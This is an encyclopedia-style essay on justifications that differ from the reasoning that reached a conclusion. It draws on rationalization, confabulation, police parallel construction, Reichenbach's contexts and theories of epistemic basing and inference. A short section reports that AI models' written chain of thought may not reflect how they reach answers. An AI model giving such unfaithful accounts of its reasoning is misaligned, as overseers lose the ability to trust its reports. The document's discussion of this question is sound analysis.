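# Parallel reconstruction: when a justification is not the reasoning that reached the conclusion

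## What parallel reconstruction means

Parallel reconstruction means justifying a conclusion with reasoning other than the reasoning that led to it. People do it when they explain their choices, and mathematicians do it when they write up a proof. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, may do it when they write out reasoning before an answer. The justification may be good, and whoever gives it may believe all of it. Philosophers of science, psychologists and computer scientists have studied parts of the subject, mostly under other names.

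A driver can get home over a bridge or by a ring road. One evening she takes the ring road because she always does. When her passenger asks why, she says that roadworks have slowed the bridge and the ring road is quicker. She heard about the roadworks on the radio that morning, and she is right that the ring road is quicker. In a second version of the story, she compares the two routes on her phone before setting off, sees the queue at the bridge and picks the ring road to avoid it. When her passenger asks why, she gives exactly the same answer.

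The *process of arrival* is the sequence of mental or computational events that produced a conclusion. For the driver, it was habit on the first evening and a comparison of routes on the second. A *justification* is an argument that the conclusion is right, and the roadworks provide one on both evenings. A *faithful report* is an account of one's reasoning that names what actually produced the conclusion, as when the driver cites the queue after checking her phone. A *reconstruction* is a justification put together by a process other than the one that produced the conclusion, as when she cites the queue after turning by habit. The passenger cannot tell from her words, or from anything about the bridge, which of the two he has heard.

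An argument is sound if its premises are true and support its conclusion. A sound argument may or may not be the reasoning that led to the conclusion, and the same is true of an unsound one, so four combinations are possible.

| | The argument was the process of arrival | The argument was not the process of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | She compares the routes on a current map and takes the quicker one. | She turns by habit, then cites roadworks that do make the bridge slower. |
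| **Unsound** | She compares the routes, but the map is a day old and the bridge has reopened. | She turns by habit, then cites roadworks that ended last week. |

The case of the driver with the old map is easy to overlook. She reports her reasoning accurately, but the reasoning is bad. If a passenger learns that a driver chose her route by habit, he knows how she chose it, but he has learned nothing about the bridge. If he learns instead that the roadworks ended last week, he knows her argument fails, but he still doesn't know how she chose.

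Philosophers of action distinguish normative reasons from motivating reasons. Gascón (2021), in *Why Did You Really Do It?*, describes a voter who backs the most honest and competent candidate and cites those qualities when asked why, but who chose her because she came from his home town. Her honesty is a normative reason, a consideration that makes the vote a good one. The shared home town is his motivating reason, the consideration he acted on. Gascón follows earlier philosophers in treating these as answers to two different questions, "what makes that action right?" and "why did you do it?".

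In ordinary speech, the word "why" covers both questions. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, imagines three shoppers who each pick the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and say they chose the brightest pair. Sylvia chose it because she thought it was the brightest, so her explanation is accurate even though her belief about the stockings is false. Roberto was influenced by the position of the stockings on the table without realising it, so his explanation is false too. Position also influenced Swati, but she takes the question as a request for a good reason to buy that pair and tries to give one. Her justification fails because the stockings are identical, but it doesn't misreport her thinking, because she wasn't trying to report it. A reconstruction therefore misleads about the process only when the speaker presents it as an account of how they reached the conclusion,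 or the listener takes it as one.

### Lying, confabulation and rationalization

A liar knows that the account is false. If the driver remembers turning by habit but tells her passenger that she checked the map, she lies. Gascón's voter is a less clear case. He knows that the candidate's honesty did not motivate him, so he lies if he presents it as his motive, but not if he is only making the case for her.

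Roberto confabulates. *Confabulation* is giving a false account of one's own thinking or behaviour while believing it to be true. Bortolotti would drop the requirement that the account be false, since a person with no access to the relevant evidence can still be right by accident. For her, the fault is giving an account without grounds for it. On either definition, the confabulator makes a claim about what happened. A mathematician who publishes a clean proof without saying how she found it makes no such claim, so she cannot be confabulating.

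*Rationalization* is finding reasons for a conclusion or act already settled on other grounds. The psychologist Cushman (2019), in *Rationalization is rational*, says that a person typically acts first, then concocts the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational, and often goes on to adopt them. Many philosophers use the word more narrowly, as an accusation. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, give the example of Dana, who gets a $20 bill in her change where she should have had a $1 bill. She keeps it, telling herself that the seller ought to be able to count, that his papers were wet last week, and that everyone does it anyway. If she had seen a stranger pocket the money, she would have thought it plainly wrong. She reached her conclusion because she wanted to keep the $20, and that wish also made her accept weaker arguments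 for it, though it isn't part of any of those arguments.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis accept that looking for reasons after the fact is often legitimate. They object to a distorting factor, something that steers the search without being evidence for the conclusion. An earlier draft of their definition, in Schwitzgebel's blog post *A Theory of Rationalization* (2015), required only that the causes of a belief be very different from the grounds the believer offers. Under that version, the habitual driver would be rationalizing. So would a mathematician who became convinced of a theorem by a lucky guess and then proved it, at least until the proof became her reason for believing it (philosophers call the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone actually holds it *basing*). Under the later definition, the two are rationalizing only if some bias shaped their arguments, which seems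 the better place to draw the line.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis also propose two tests. The first is whether the person would have stayed about as confident if the stated justification had not been available, either finding another argument or giving up on arguing. The second is whether the person would have found the argument too weak if they had not had the preference. A yes to both suggests rationalization, though they treat the tests as diagnostic and not as a definition. Even a determined rationalizer sometimes finds an argument strong enough to have satisfied her without the bias. Schwitzgebel had already noted in *What is "Rationalization"?* (2007) that a sound justification can still be a rationalization.

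### Where the phrase comes from

"Parallel reconstruction" is not an established term. It turned up in an online discussion of *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, an essay by the science journalist John Pavlus that Quanta Magazine published in July 2026. Pavlus wanted to know whether the text that some AI models write before answering, their *chain of thought*, has much to do with how they get the answer. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told him that the text isn't necessarily faithful to what goes on inside the model.

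Some readers replied that people are no different, since they mostly fit a story to their decisions afterwards. One commenter objected that this confused reasoning with "parallel reconstruction", and said that reasoning may be rare in everyday decisions but is fundamental to working out an algorithm or a mathematical proof. Others disagreed even about proofs. They said that someone asked halfway through a proof why they tried one move and not another will answer that it seemed right, or looked like something they had seen before. That is a *hunch*, a judgement that arrives without steps the thinker can state. On this view, people find most of their steps by hunch and work out the explicit argument later. A few readers cited experiments on split-brain patients as evidence that people readily invent explanations after the fact.

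The disagreement is real, though how people think can't be settled by a comment thread. Proofs and algorithms are a fair place to test it, because that is where explicit steps seem most necessary.

The commenter put the phrase in quotation marks and did not define it. It closely resembles "parallel construction", a police practice that another participant in the same discussion compared by name to language models' explanations. "Parallel reconstruction" may derive from that term, but this is an inference from the resemblance.

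### Parallel construction

Reuters' *US directs agents to cover up program used to investigate Americans* (2013) made the police practice widely known. The Special Operations Division of the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) was passing tips from wiretaps, informants, intelligence intercepts and a database of telephone records to police across the country. The reporters, Shiffman and Cooke, obtained documents instructing agents to keep the division out of their reports, affidavits and testimony, and to use "normal investigative techniques to recreate the information". A former agent said the division would tell agents only to look for a certain vehicle at a certain truck stop at a certain time. The agents would ask the state police to find a pretext for pulling it over, and a drug dog would then search it. After the arrest, the agents would pretend that the investigation had begun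 with the traffic stop.

Human Rights Watch's *Dark Side* (January 2018) defines parallel construction as a deliberate effort to conceal the true origins of evidence by creating another explanation of how the authorities found it. Based on records from 95 criminal cases and 24 interviews, it concludes that officials use the practice often, possibly every day. Its frequency is hard to establish because parallel construction is meant to keep outsiders from knowing that it has happened.

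In the truck-stop case the drugs are real, and everything in the second trail, including the traffic offence, may be accurate too. But the claim that the case started with the traffic stop is false, and that matters whatever was in the truck. US judges normally exclude evidence that the authorities obtained illegally, but a defendant who never hears of a wiretap cannot challenge it. Nor can she ask for material that might reveal entrapment, a mistake or a biased witness. DEA officials defended the practice to Shiffman and Cooke as a legal way to protect sources, "decades old, a bedrock concept". In a Florida case, an agent told a federal prosecutor that the investigation had begun with an informant. When the prosecutor learned that it had begun with a National Security Agency intercept, he lost confidence in the investigation and never filed charges.

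Human Rights Watch explains that a court may admit evidence from a later, lawful seizure if that seizure is genuinely independent of an earlier unlawful one. A traffic stop that police make because of a tip hardly looks independent of the tip. At a 2013 hearing in California, a judge raised a similar worry about a legal search that happened only because police had already learned something about the case from an illegal one. The prosecutor said he had no such concern. A second route to a conclusion counts for more when it could have led to a different one, and this is also true of arguments outside court.

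The comparison with the driver is limited, because the agents know where the case began and hide it. The driver may not be hiding anything, and may not even know that she chose out of habit.

### Reichenbach's distinction

In *Experience and Prediction*, the philosopher Reichenbach (1938) described an openly acknowledged kind of reconstruction. He observed that actual thinking is vague and fluctuating and skips steps that a complete argument would need, so a theory of knowledge could not be both logically complete and true to the psychology. He therefore had philosophers study a "logical substitute" for the real process, which keeps the starting point and result of the thinking but replaces the steps between them with ones that can be justified. He called this *rational reconstruction*, a term he took from Rudolf Carnap, and illustrated it with the difference between how a mathematician finds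 a theorem and how she presents it to the public. He placed the finding in the "context of discovery" and the presentation in the "context of justification".

Reichenbach drew the distinction to separate the theory of knowledge from psychology, as Richardson (2006) explains, so nobody can object to a reconstruction merely because the actual thinking went differently. But his "postulate of correspondence" requires the reconstruction to stay connected to the actual thinking. He even considered the reconstruction, in a certain sense, a better way of thinking, and remarked that people who see their thoughts set out in this form feel that they understand them only now. That feeling may be a sign of real progress, but it may also tempt a thinker to remember the reconstruction as the original reasoning.

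Reichenbach gave philosophers three tasks, which were to describe scientific knowledge, to criticise it and to advise scientists. Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, argues that his context of justification covers only the describing. On her reading, a reconstruction can contain logical errors, which the critic must then find, whereas later readers often take the context of justification to mean the part of science that has passed inspection. Aufrecht contrasts Reichenbach's distinction with a "lean" version that the philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene proposed, which only separates the question of how someone came to accept a claim from the question of whether the claim is justified.

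For much of the twentieth century, philosophers used the distinction to exclude discovery from their field, arguing that new ideas come from leaps that follow no rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, most now agree that philosophical and empirical work on discovery can be combined. The lean version of the distinction is compatible with this view because it doesn't claim that discovery is irrational. It also shows why a published proof doesn't deceive readers who know the custom. They don't expect it to recount how the result was found, whereas a court reading a police report expects to learn how the case began.

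We can ask three questions about any justification. The first is whether it describes the reasoning that reached the conclusion. One way to find out is a *dependence test*, which changes or removes a stated step to see whether the conclusion changes too. In the driver's case, that means clearing the bridge and seeing whether she still takes the ring road. The second is whether the justification supports the conclusion, which someone would have to check by looking at the traffic. The third is whether the difference between the justification and the actual reasoning matters. It doesn't matter to a passenger who only wants to get home tonight, but it will if he rides with her again next month and the roadworks have moved to the ring road.

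## When a belief rests on an argument

The driver who turned by habit had heard about the roadworks that morning, so she had a good reason to take the ring road, but it wasn't why she took it. The same can happen with beliefs. Suppose two jurors sit through a burglary trial. A witness testifies that the defendant was at the shop, his fingerprints are on the safe, and the police found the money in his flat. The first juror votes to convict because of this evidence. The second understands the evidence just as well, but she disliked the defendant as soon as he walked in, and she would be equally sure of his guilt if the police had found nothing. When the foreman asks for their reasons, both cite the fingerprints and the money.

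Both jurors have *propositional justification* for believing that the defendant is guilty, meaning that they have good reasons available for the belief. Only the juror who believes it because of those reasons has *doxastic justification*. Philosophers usually explain the difference by what each belief is based on. The hostile juror's belief isn't based on the evidence, even if she tells the foreman that it is.

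Goldman draws a similar distinction in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). *Ex post* justification applies to a belief that someone actually holds, while *ex ante* justification is the kind we attribute when we tell someone who is still undecided that she would be justified in believing something. On his account, a person is justified ex ante if she has a reliable way of thinking available that would take her from her present state of mind to a justified belief. The hostile juror meets that condition because she could reason from the fingerprints, even though she hasn't.

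A belief based on good evidence may still not be justified. In *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, Bondy and Carter borrow an example from the philosopher John Turri. Two jurors have the same facts, which make it very likely that a man called Mansour is guilty. Miss Proper sees that the facts make his guilt likely, while Miss Improper thinks they do because of tea leaves. Miss Improper believes he is guilty because of the facts, but she uses them so badly that her belief isn't justified. The basis of a belief is therefore only the reasons a person holds it for, good or bad. If someone expects rain because of her horoscope, her belief is based on the horoscope, even though that is a bad reason.

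### Reasons as causes

The simplest account of how the first two jurors differ is that the evidence caused one juror's belief and not the other's. Most theories of basing start from this idea, but they disagree about whether the reason must have produced the belief or be sustaining it now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* gives the example of people who believe that tigers are native to Asia but have long forgotten how they learned it. If only present causes count, their belief no longer rests on whatever they learned it from. But a theory that counts only original causes implies that nobody can come to hold an old belief for a new reason. People plainly do, which is why Sylvan (2016), in *Epistemic Reasons II*, dismisses that view.

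In 1989 the philosopher Paul Moser defined resting on a reason in terms of present causes. On his definition, a person's belief that P rests on a reason Q if her believing Q and her associating P with Q presently sustain that belief. To associate them, she must at some time have been directly aware that Q supports P, and as a result be disposed to think of Q when she considers her evidence for P. Moser adds that the sustaining must happen "in a nondeviant manner".

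Alvin Plantinga's story of the spilled tea shows why a causal theory needs a phrase like this. A man suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops his cup, scalds his leg, and then believes that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees Sylvia helped cause his belief about his leg, but it isn't his reason for it. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. Moser's association condition rules out the belief about Sylvia as his reason, because the man has never treated Sylvia's arrival as evidence about his leg.

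An example from Ram Neta is harder to deal with. Roderick is dying and consoles himself that he solved a famous problem in philosophy. A visitor proves to him that the solution fails. Roderick thinks this failure shows that his life was worthless and falls into despair, and the despair makes him believe that his life was worthless. He has the reason, thinks it supports the conclusion, and was led by it to believe the conclusion, but he never inferred the conclusion from it. Moser's definition excludes Roderick only through the word "nondeviant", so it is incomplete until someone explains what that word means.

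Moser may also ask for too much. Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, imagines a bar that feeds its customers subliminal messages about hot pretzels. The customers come to believe that the bar sells pretzels without noticing the messages. Korcz thinks that if they respond to such messages reliably, we could credit them with knowledge, and their belief would then rest on a reason they have never been aware of.

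Turri, in *Believing For a Reason* (2011), defends the causal theory but admits that deviance is a serious and widely recognised problem for it. He proposes that a person believes something for a reason only when the reason's causing the belief manifests one of her cognitive traits, such as a habit of trusting her eyes or of drawing a familiar kind of inference. In the tea example, the way the thought of Sylvia leads to the belief about a sore leg manifests no such trait. Sylvan replies that a person could have a settled bad habit of moving from one thought to another that she believes is unrelated. It's hard to accept that the first thought is then her reason for the second.

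Kevin McCain (2012) tries to get rid of deviant chains by counting only the last link. He uses an *interventionist* account of causation, on which X causes Y if changing X would change Y in a regular way, leaving aside any backup causes. X is a direct cause if the change would still make a difference with everything else held fixed. On his definition, a belief rests on a set of reasons when three conditions hold:

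1. Each reason is a direct cause of the belief.
2. Each reason is actually at work.
3. The reasons are enough together, so that the person would still hold the belief if we switched off all its other direct causes.

This is the idea behind a dependence test, applied to one person's beliefs. It handles the tea example because, if we hold the pain fixed, the man would believe the same thing about his leg whether or not he saw Sylvia.

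A drawback of this account is that a belief isn't based on the earlier steps in a chain of reasoning. In McCain's example, Sally infers q from p, then t from q. Once she believes q, her belief that p is not a direct cause of her belief that t, so her belief that t isn't based on it. By the same logic, a mathematician's belief in a theorem would be based only on the last few lines of a long proof. McCain answers that the belief still depends on the earlier steps even though it isn't based on them. This answer is consistent, but someone who asks the mathematician for her reasons usually wants the whole proof.

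### The superstitious lawyer

In 1971 Keith Lehrer published an example that threatens every account of this kind. A lawyer's client is accused of eight murders. The evidence shows that the client committed seven, and everyone believes he also committed the eighth. The lawyer has absolute faith in tarot cards, so when a reading indicates that his client is innocent of the eighth murder, he believes it. He then goes back over the evidence, finds a complicated but valid argument that his client is innocent of that murder, and sees that the argument works. But the murders were so gruesome that the lawyer, like everyone else, badly wants to believe the police have caught the killer of all eight victims. Without the cards, this wish would have made him doubt his client's innocence despite the argument.

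Set out in steps, the case against causal accounts runs as follows:

1. The cards caused the lawyer's belief, and they alone keep it in place.
2. The argument he found later proves his client's innocence, and he recognises that it does.
3. The argument plays no part in causing or sustaining his belief.
4. He nevertheless knows that his client is innocent, so his belief is justified.
5. A belief is justified only if it rests on a good reason, and the argument is the only good reason he has.
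6. His belief therefore rests on a reason that plays no part in causing it.

Sylvan points out that we have to take the third step strictly. If the argument helps sustain the belief even a little, a causal account can count it as a basis and the example fails.

Goldman rejects the fourth step. To the extent that he clearly imagines the cards alone fixing the lawyer's belief, it seems wrong to him to call the belief knowledge, or even justified. He says this only in a footnote, but it fits his theory that a belief is justified if reliable thinking produced it. He allows that a belief may have several causal histories and requires at least one to be reliable throughout. That doesn't help the lawyer, because the argument isn't part of any causal history of his belief.

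Robert Audi gives three reasons for the same verdict. If the cards had indicated guilt, the lawyer would have believed something false. He would have believed in his client's innocence even if the client had been guilty. And he would have believed other falsehoods about the crime if the cards had indicated them, for instance that the client's spouse did it. He therefore seems to be right by luck. Korcz answers that all three problems arise because the cards are unreliable, so we can suppose instead that they are reliable and that the lawyer knows it. But this change weakens the example, because the cards alone would then give him a good reason for his belief, and his being justified would no longer show that the belief rests on the argument.

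The philosopher Kevin Wallbridge doubts that there could be such a lawyer. Without the cards, the lawyer would have to accept certain facts, see that they prove his client innocent, and still believe that his client is guilty. Wallbridge thinks that such a person either hasn't grasped what it means for one thing to prove another or doesn't really hold the belief. A more realistic lawyer would be in denial. The evidence convinces him, but he represses the belief because he wants the case closed, and the cards only allow him to admit it. This lawyer knows that his client is innocent, but the evidence is also a cause of his belief. Wallbridge suggests that philosophers who think Lehrer's lawyer has knowledge are imagining someone like this, which would explain why the example has divided people for so long.

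### Accounts that make room for the lawyer

Marshall Swain agreed with Lehrer about the lawyer and looked for a looser causal connection. On his *counterfactual* account, a belief rests on a reason if the reason causes it, or would have caused it in the right circumstances. To find these, we take away the belief's actual causes, keep the belief and the reason, and change as little else as possible. If the reason would then have caused the belief, Swain calls it a *pseudo-overdeterminant*. In the lawyer's case, we take away the cards, but he still has the argument and still believes his client is innocent. His wish to believe the client is guilty must be gone too, since it would have blocked his belief in the client's innocence. Nothing then stops the argument from causing that belief, so on Swain's account the belief rests on the argument.

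Joseph Tolliver objects with the example of a physics student who measures a pendulum, finds that it is a metre long, and calculates that a full swing takes about two seconds. Her belief about the swing rests on her belief about the length. But she also knows how to calculate the length from the swing. If she had held both beliefs without measuring the pendulum, her belief about the swing would have caused her belief about the length. Swain then has to say that her belief about the length rests on a figure she calculated from it.

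Korcz adds a case in which a lawyer sees the argument but dismisses it, because the cards have persuaded her that her client's innocence depends only on his character. Without the cards, she would not have had her doubts, and the argument would have convinced her. On Swain's account, her belief therefore rests on an argument she rejects.

*Doxastic* accounts replace the causal condition with one about what the person thinks of the reason. In the simplest version, a belief rests on a reason if the person believes that the reason is a good one for holding it. The lawyer believes this about his argument, so on this account his belief rests on it. But people can come to believe this in many ways, including on someone else's word. Suppose Ezekiel belongs to a cult and accepts whatever its leader, Exidor, tells him. Exidor tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he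 believes. Ezekiel agrees, but his belief that it is Tuesday still doesn't rest on his belief in God.

People can also be wrong about their own reasons. In Korcz's example, Wiley has read so much about roadrunners and watched so many films of them that he has many images of them in his mind. He drives into the desert, sees a blur cross the road, and correctly works out from his reading that it was a roadrunner. When asked how he knows, he says he saw the bird clearly. He would never mention the blur or the reading, which are what his belief rests on. He is confabulating a false reason, even though his real one is good. Jonathan Schaffer (2010) imagines an extreme case in which a demon leaves people's beliefs true and their reasons adequate, but switches which beliefs rest on which reasons without their noticing.

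Bondy and Carter defend a doxastic account for conscious reasoning. They argue that the lawyer makes an inference, and that a person who infers a conclusion from premises bases her belief in the conclusion on them. To infer, on their view, is to believe that your belief in the premises is a good reason for your belief in the conclusion. Roderick fails this test because he never connects his two beliefs this way. They also replace Lehrer's example with a cleaner one. Brain scientists have ensured that evidence about a lawyer's client has no effect on what she believes. She reasons carefully through good evidence of his innocence, sees that it is good, and would let it affect her belief if she could. Bondy and Carter think that her belief rests on the evidence and is plausibly justified by it.

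Bondy and Carter don't insist that Lehrer's lawyer has knowledge, since he could easily have drawn a different card, and they think this makes Goldman's objection less relevant. But Goldman denied both that the belief was knowledge and that it was justified, so the second half of his objection still stands. The case of the brain scientists shows the disagreement clearly. The lawyer has appraised the evidence as well as anyone could, but it has nothing to do with why she is sure. Bondy and Carter reply that a basis can explain a belief without causing it. Their answer is attractive if we want to know whether she has handled the evidence as she should, but it is hard to see how evidence that makes no difference to her belief could be the reason she holds it.

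Two further accounts combine causation and judgement. Korcz's theory, from 2000, accepts either. A belief rests on a reason if the reason causes it in the right way and the person hasn't rejected the reason, or if she has judged the reason to be a good one by considering the reason and the belief themselves. On this theory the lawyer's belief rests on the reason, but Ezekiel's doesn't, because he got his judgement from Exidor. Critics suspect that Korcz has just joined two theories to cover the awkward cases. He replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that there really are two ways to take account of a reason, since it can act on a person directly or she can reflect on it.

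Ye, in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* (2020), requires both. A belief rests on a reason when the reason causes the belief, and does so because the person believes that the reason supports it. This rules out the spilled tea and the superstitious lawyer, whose argument doesn't cause his belief. Young children are a harder case, since they seem to have reasons but may lack the concept of a reason. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Ye answers that a child can take one thing to support another without putting it into words, and that a child who can't do even this is no different from the man with the tea. Roderick may be a problem for Ye too, since his despair is partly caused by his belief that his failure makes his life worthless.

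### From a hunch to a proof

A person can keep a belief but change the reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who believes Pablo Neruda was a great poet on the grounds that every great poet is a revolutionary and Neruda was a revolutionary. He later notices that the conclusion doesn't follow. By then he also believes that everyone who wins the Nobel Prize in Literature is a great poet, and that Neruda won it. He still accepts both of his original premises and has never stopped believing that Neruda was a great poet, but his belief now rests on the argument about the prize.

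A hunch can give way to a proof in the same way. Suppose a mathematician feels sure that a statement about prime numbers is true, though she can't say why. Her belief may rest on nothing. Bondy and Carter take that view of a woman who wakes up certain that it will rain, though they also accept calling the hunch her basis. The mathematician later finds a proof. This doesn't automatically change what her belief rests on, since she could send the proof to a journal and go on trusting her hunch.

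For her belief to rest on the proof instead of the hunch, two things must change. First, she must be able to keep the belief without relying on the hunch. Learning that her hunches about primes are wrong half the time ought to have shaken her belief before she had the proof, but it no longer needs to. Second, she must stop believing the theorem if the proof fails, for example if a colleague finds a gap that she can't repair. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes a *dispositional* account that defines basing in a similar way. Roughly, a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise the belief or give it up on losing the reason.

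It is possible for only one of these things to change. When the colleague finds the gap, the mathematician may go on believing the theorem because she still has the hunch. Her belief is then like a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle, which would stand on either the four or the one. A causal account can say that such a belief rests on both supports. The dispositional account has more difficulty saying this, because she wouldn't revise the belief if she lost only one of them, unless becoming a little less sure counts as revising it. So if her belief survives the loss of the hunch, the proof can support it alone. The hunch has stopped supporting it only if she also gives up the belief when she loses the proof.

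The proof must also be convincing without the hunch. Suppose she accepted a doubtful step only because she was already sure of the theorem. If she lost confidence in her hunch, she would start to doubt that step too, and so lose confidence in both the proof and the theorem.

None of this changes how she first came to believe the theorem. Once her belief rests on the proof, she can truthfully say that she believes the theorem because of the proof, but not that the proof led her to it. The proof began as a reconstruction and is now her reason for the belief. Even on Goldman's theory, which makes justification depend on a belief's history, a worthless hunch at the start needn't leave the belief unjustified, because that history now also includes the proof, which is a better basis.

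### Answering for a belief

Adam Leite, in *What the Basing Relation can Teach Us About the Theory of Justification*, argues that being justified in a belief is partly a matter of being able to justify it responsibly. He proposes that what a belief rests on depends on the person's commitments, and so on how she deliberates and how she answers challenges. He rejects the common view that being justified has nothing to do with the activity of justifying, which allows a person to hold a justified belief without being able to defend it to anyone. He argues that this view undermines itself, because it needs basing to explain what it is to be justified but leaves basing unable to explain it.

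The two jurors show why this is appealing. Suppose the foreman tells them that the laboratory mixed up the fingerprints. The first juror had based her verdict on them, so she considers whether the rest of the evidence is enough. The hostile juror moves on to the money, and if the money turned out to be the defendant's own, she would find another reason. She gave the same reasons as the first juror but was never committed to them, and a few minutes of questioning can reveal this.

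Goldman's theory supplies one objection. Someone may have had excellent evidence for a belief and forgotten it. She can no longer offer a justification, but it seems harsh to say that her belief is no longer justified. There is also a threat of regress. If she must be able to defend her belief with a reason, a questioner can ask her to defend that reason, and then the reason for that, so Leite has to explain where she may responsibly stop.

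Hilary Kornblith's objection to theories that tie justification to giving reasons is more damaging here. He cites psychological research suggesting that people are not very good at identifying the causes of their own beliefs. If so, the reasons they give may have little to do with why they hold those beliefs, and the hostile juror may be sincere. *Putting Reasons in their Place* (Gascón 2020) defends a conception of reasons meant to accommodate this research. Leite could answer that what matters is whether a person stands by a reason, which she can do without knowing what caused her belief. But this makes his account less useful for finding out how she reached that belief.

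### The mathematician who guessed first

We can compare the accounts using the mathematician who had a hunch and later a proof. In one version of the case, the proof has replaced the hunch as the basis for her belief. In the other, she has worked through the proof and agrees that it is correct, but her belief does not depend on it at all.

| Account | Does her belief rest on the proof if the proof keeps it in place? | Does it if the proof has no effect on it? |
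|---|---|---|
| Original cause | No, because the hunch came first | No |
| Sustaining cause (Moser) | Yes, if she has seen how the proof supports the theorem | No |
| Interventionist (McCain) | Yes, but directly only on the final steps | No |
| Counterfactual (Swain) | Yes | Yes, if it would have sustained her belief without the hunch |
| Doxastic | Yes | Yes, because she thinks it a good reason |
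| Cause or considered judgement (Korcz) | Yes | Yes, because she judged it by working through it |
| Cause and belief in support (Ye) | Yes, if it does so because she thinks it supports the theorem | No |
| Commitment (Leite) | Yes, if she would answer for the theorem with it | Only if she is committed to it and would reconsider if it failed |

A guess can turn into a belief that rests on a proof, according to every account except the view that only original causes count, which hardly anyone should want. The accounts differ on the mathematician whose proof has no effect on her belief. The causal account seems right about why she believes the theorem, because she would be just as sure if the proof had an unrepairable gap. If a reader who never had her hunch checks the proof and accepts the theorem because of it, his belief rests on the proof even if hers never did.

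## What step-by-step reasoning requires

A woman works out 47 × 36 on paper. She multiplies 47 by 6 and writes 282, multiplies 47 by 30 and writes 1410, then adds the two and gets 1692. A schoolboy already remembers that the answer is 1692, but his teacher wants to see working, so he writes the same two lines above the same total. The two sheets look the same, but only the woman got her answer by reasoning through the lines. It is hard to say what she did that he didn't, since he had the same thoughts in the same order and every line he wrote is correct.

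### Reasoning and arguments

Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, warned against equating reasoning with argument or proof. An argument consists of premises and a conclusion. Reasoning is a procedure for changing one's beliefs, and it can remove beliefs as well as add them. Suppose a man believes that the bakery opens on Mondays and that today is Monday. These beliefs imply that the bakery is open. If he then finds it closed, he should give up one of them rather than believe that it is open, but logic doesn't determine which one. Logic also doesn't determine which consequences are worth drawing. His beliefs imply that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002 and endlessly many similar things, and Harman thinks it would be irrational to fill a finite mind with them.

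A person can therefore reason with a written argument or leave it unused. Bacelar Valente, in *Mathematical proofs and metareasoning*, describes a written proof as a guide. The reader has to get from each line to the next by her own thinking, and if it goes well, each step feels correct to her. The schoolboy has produced an argument for 1692 without using it to change any belief.

Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 how wide this gap is. In *What the Tortoise said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts two statements:

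- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

The Tortoise doesn't yet accept (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it but still doesn't accept Z. He says he must first grant (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. He grants that too, but then needs (E). When the narrator passes by some months later, Achilles has nearly filled his notebook, and the Tortoise thinks they have reached step one thousand and one.

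So what takes a thinker from premises to a conclusion can't be another premise. Calling C a rule instead of a premise doesn't help, because the Tortoise would agree to the rule too. Harman accepts the usual moral, that the Tortoise lacks a disposition to draw the conclusion, but denies that this shows anything special about logic. Writing more lines likewise can't show that the schoolboy worked out his answer, because he could write any number of them and still be relying on his memory.

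### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Inference also takes more than a disposition to go from one thought to another. The philosopher Paul Boghossian imagines a depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having so much fun, goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought reliably causes the second, but he hasn't inferred the second from the first. To exclude such cases, Boghossian proposes the *Taking Condition*, under which a person infers a conclusion only if she takes her premises to support it and draws it because of this.

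The condition has to cover quick, ordinary thinking. *What is inference?* (Boghossian, 2012) gives the example of someone who wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, concludes that the streets are wet and chooses shoes accordingly. She is unlikely to have told herself that the rain supports her conclusion. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) answers that she tacitly takes the rain to support it, much as a practised phone user follows the steps for unlocking the phone and recalls them only when something goes wrong. He thinks we need the condition to explain why people are responsible for their inferences, when nobody is to blame for digesting badly. He concludes that computers don't infer in this sense, because we hold their designers and users responsible instead.

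McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, raise three difficulties. One is that the condition, like Ye's theory of basing, seems too demanding for young children and animals. For example, a boy playing hide and seek might see a girl's bicycle against a tree and work out that she must be hiding behind a different tree. Boghossian replies that children understand the word "so" early, and that they may begin to grasp what follows from what when they learn to tell appearance from reality, at about three or four.

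The next difficulty is explaining what makes it reasonable to take the premises to support the conclusion. A detective takes the butler's fingerprints on the weapon to support the butler's guilt. He would normally have inferred this support from something more general about fingerprints, but then he would also have to take the premises of that inference to support its conclusion, and so on without end. Boghossian appeals to intuition to stop the regress. In basic cases, it simply strikes the thinker that the conclusion follows. McHugh and Way agree that intuitions have an advantage, since arguably they don't need further support.

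They also ask what role is played by taking the premises to support the conclusion. If this taking acts as another premise, Achilles's regress starts again, because the thinker must also take the enlarged set of premises to support the conclusion. Boghossian compares the taking to a tennis player's intention to hit a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right. The intention guides her stroke without her inferring anything from it. The comparison is a good one, but a trained disposition would explain the stroke about as well, and it isn't clear what the taking adds. McHugh and Way make two weaker claims, neither of which requires the thinker to have any thought about support. Someone who infers treats her premises as if they supported the conclusion, and it is irrational to infer from your horoscope that you will pass a test while judging that horoscopes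 don't support such conclusions.

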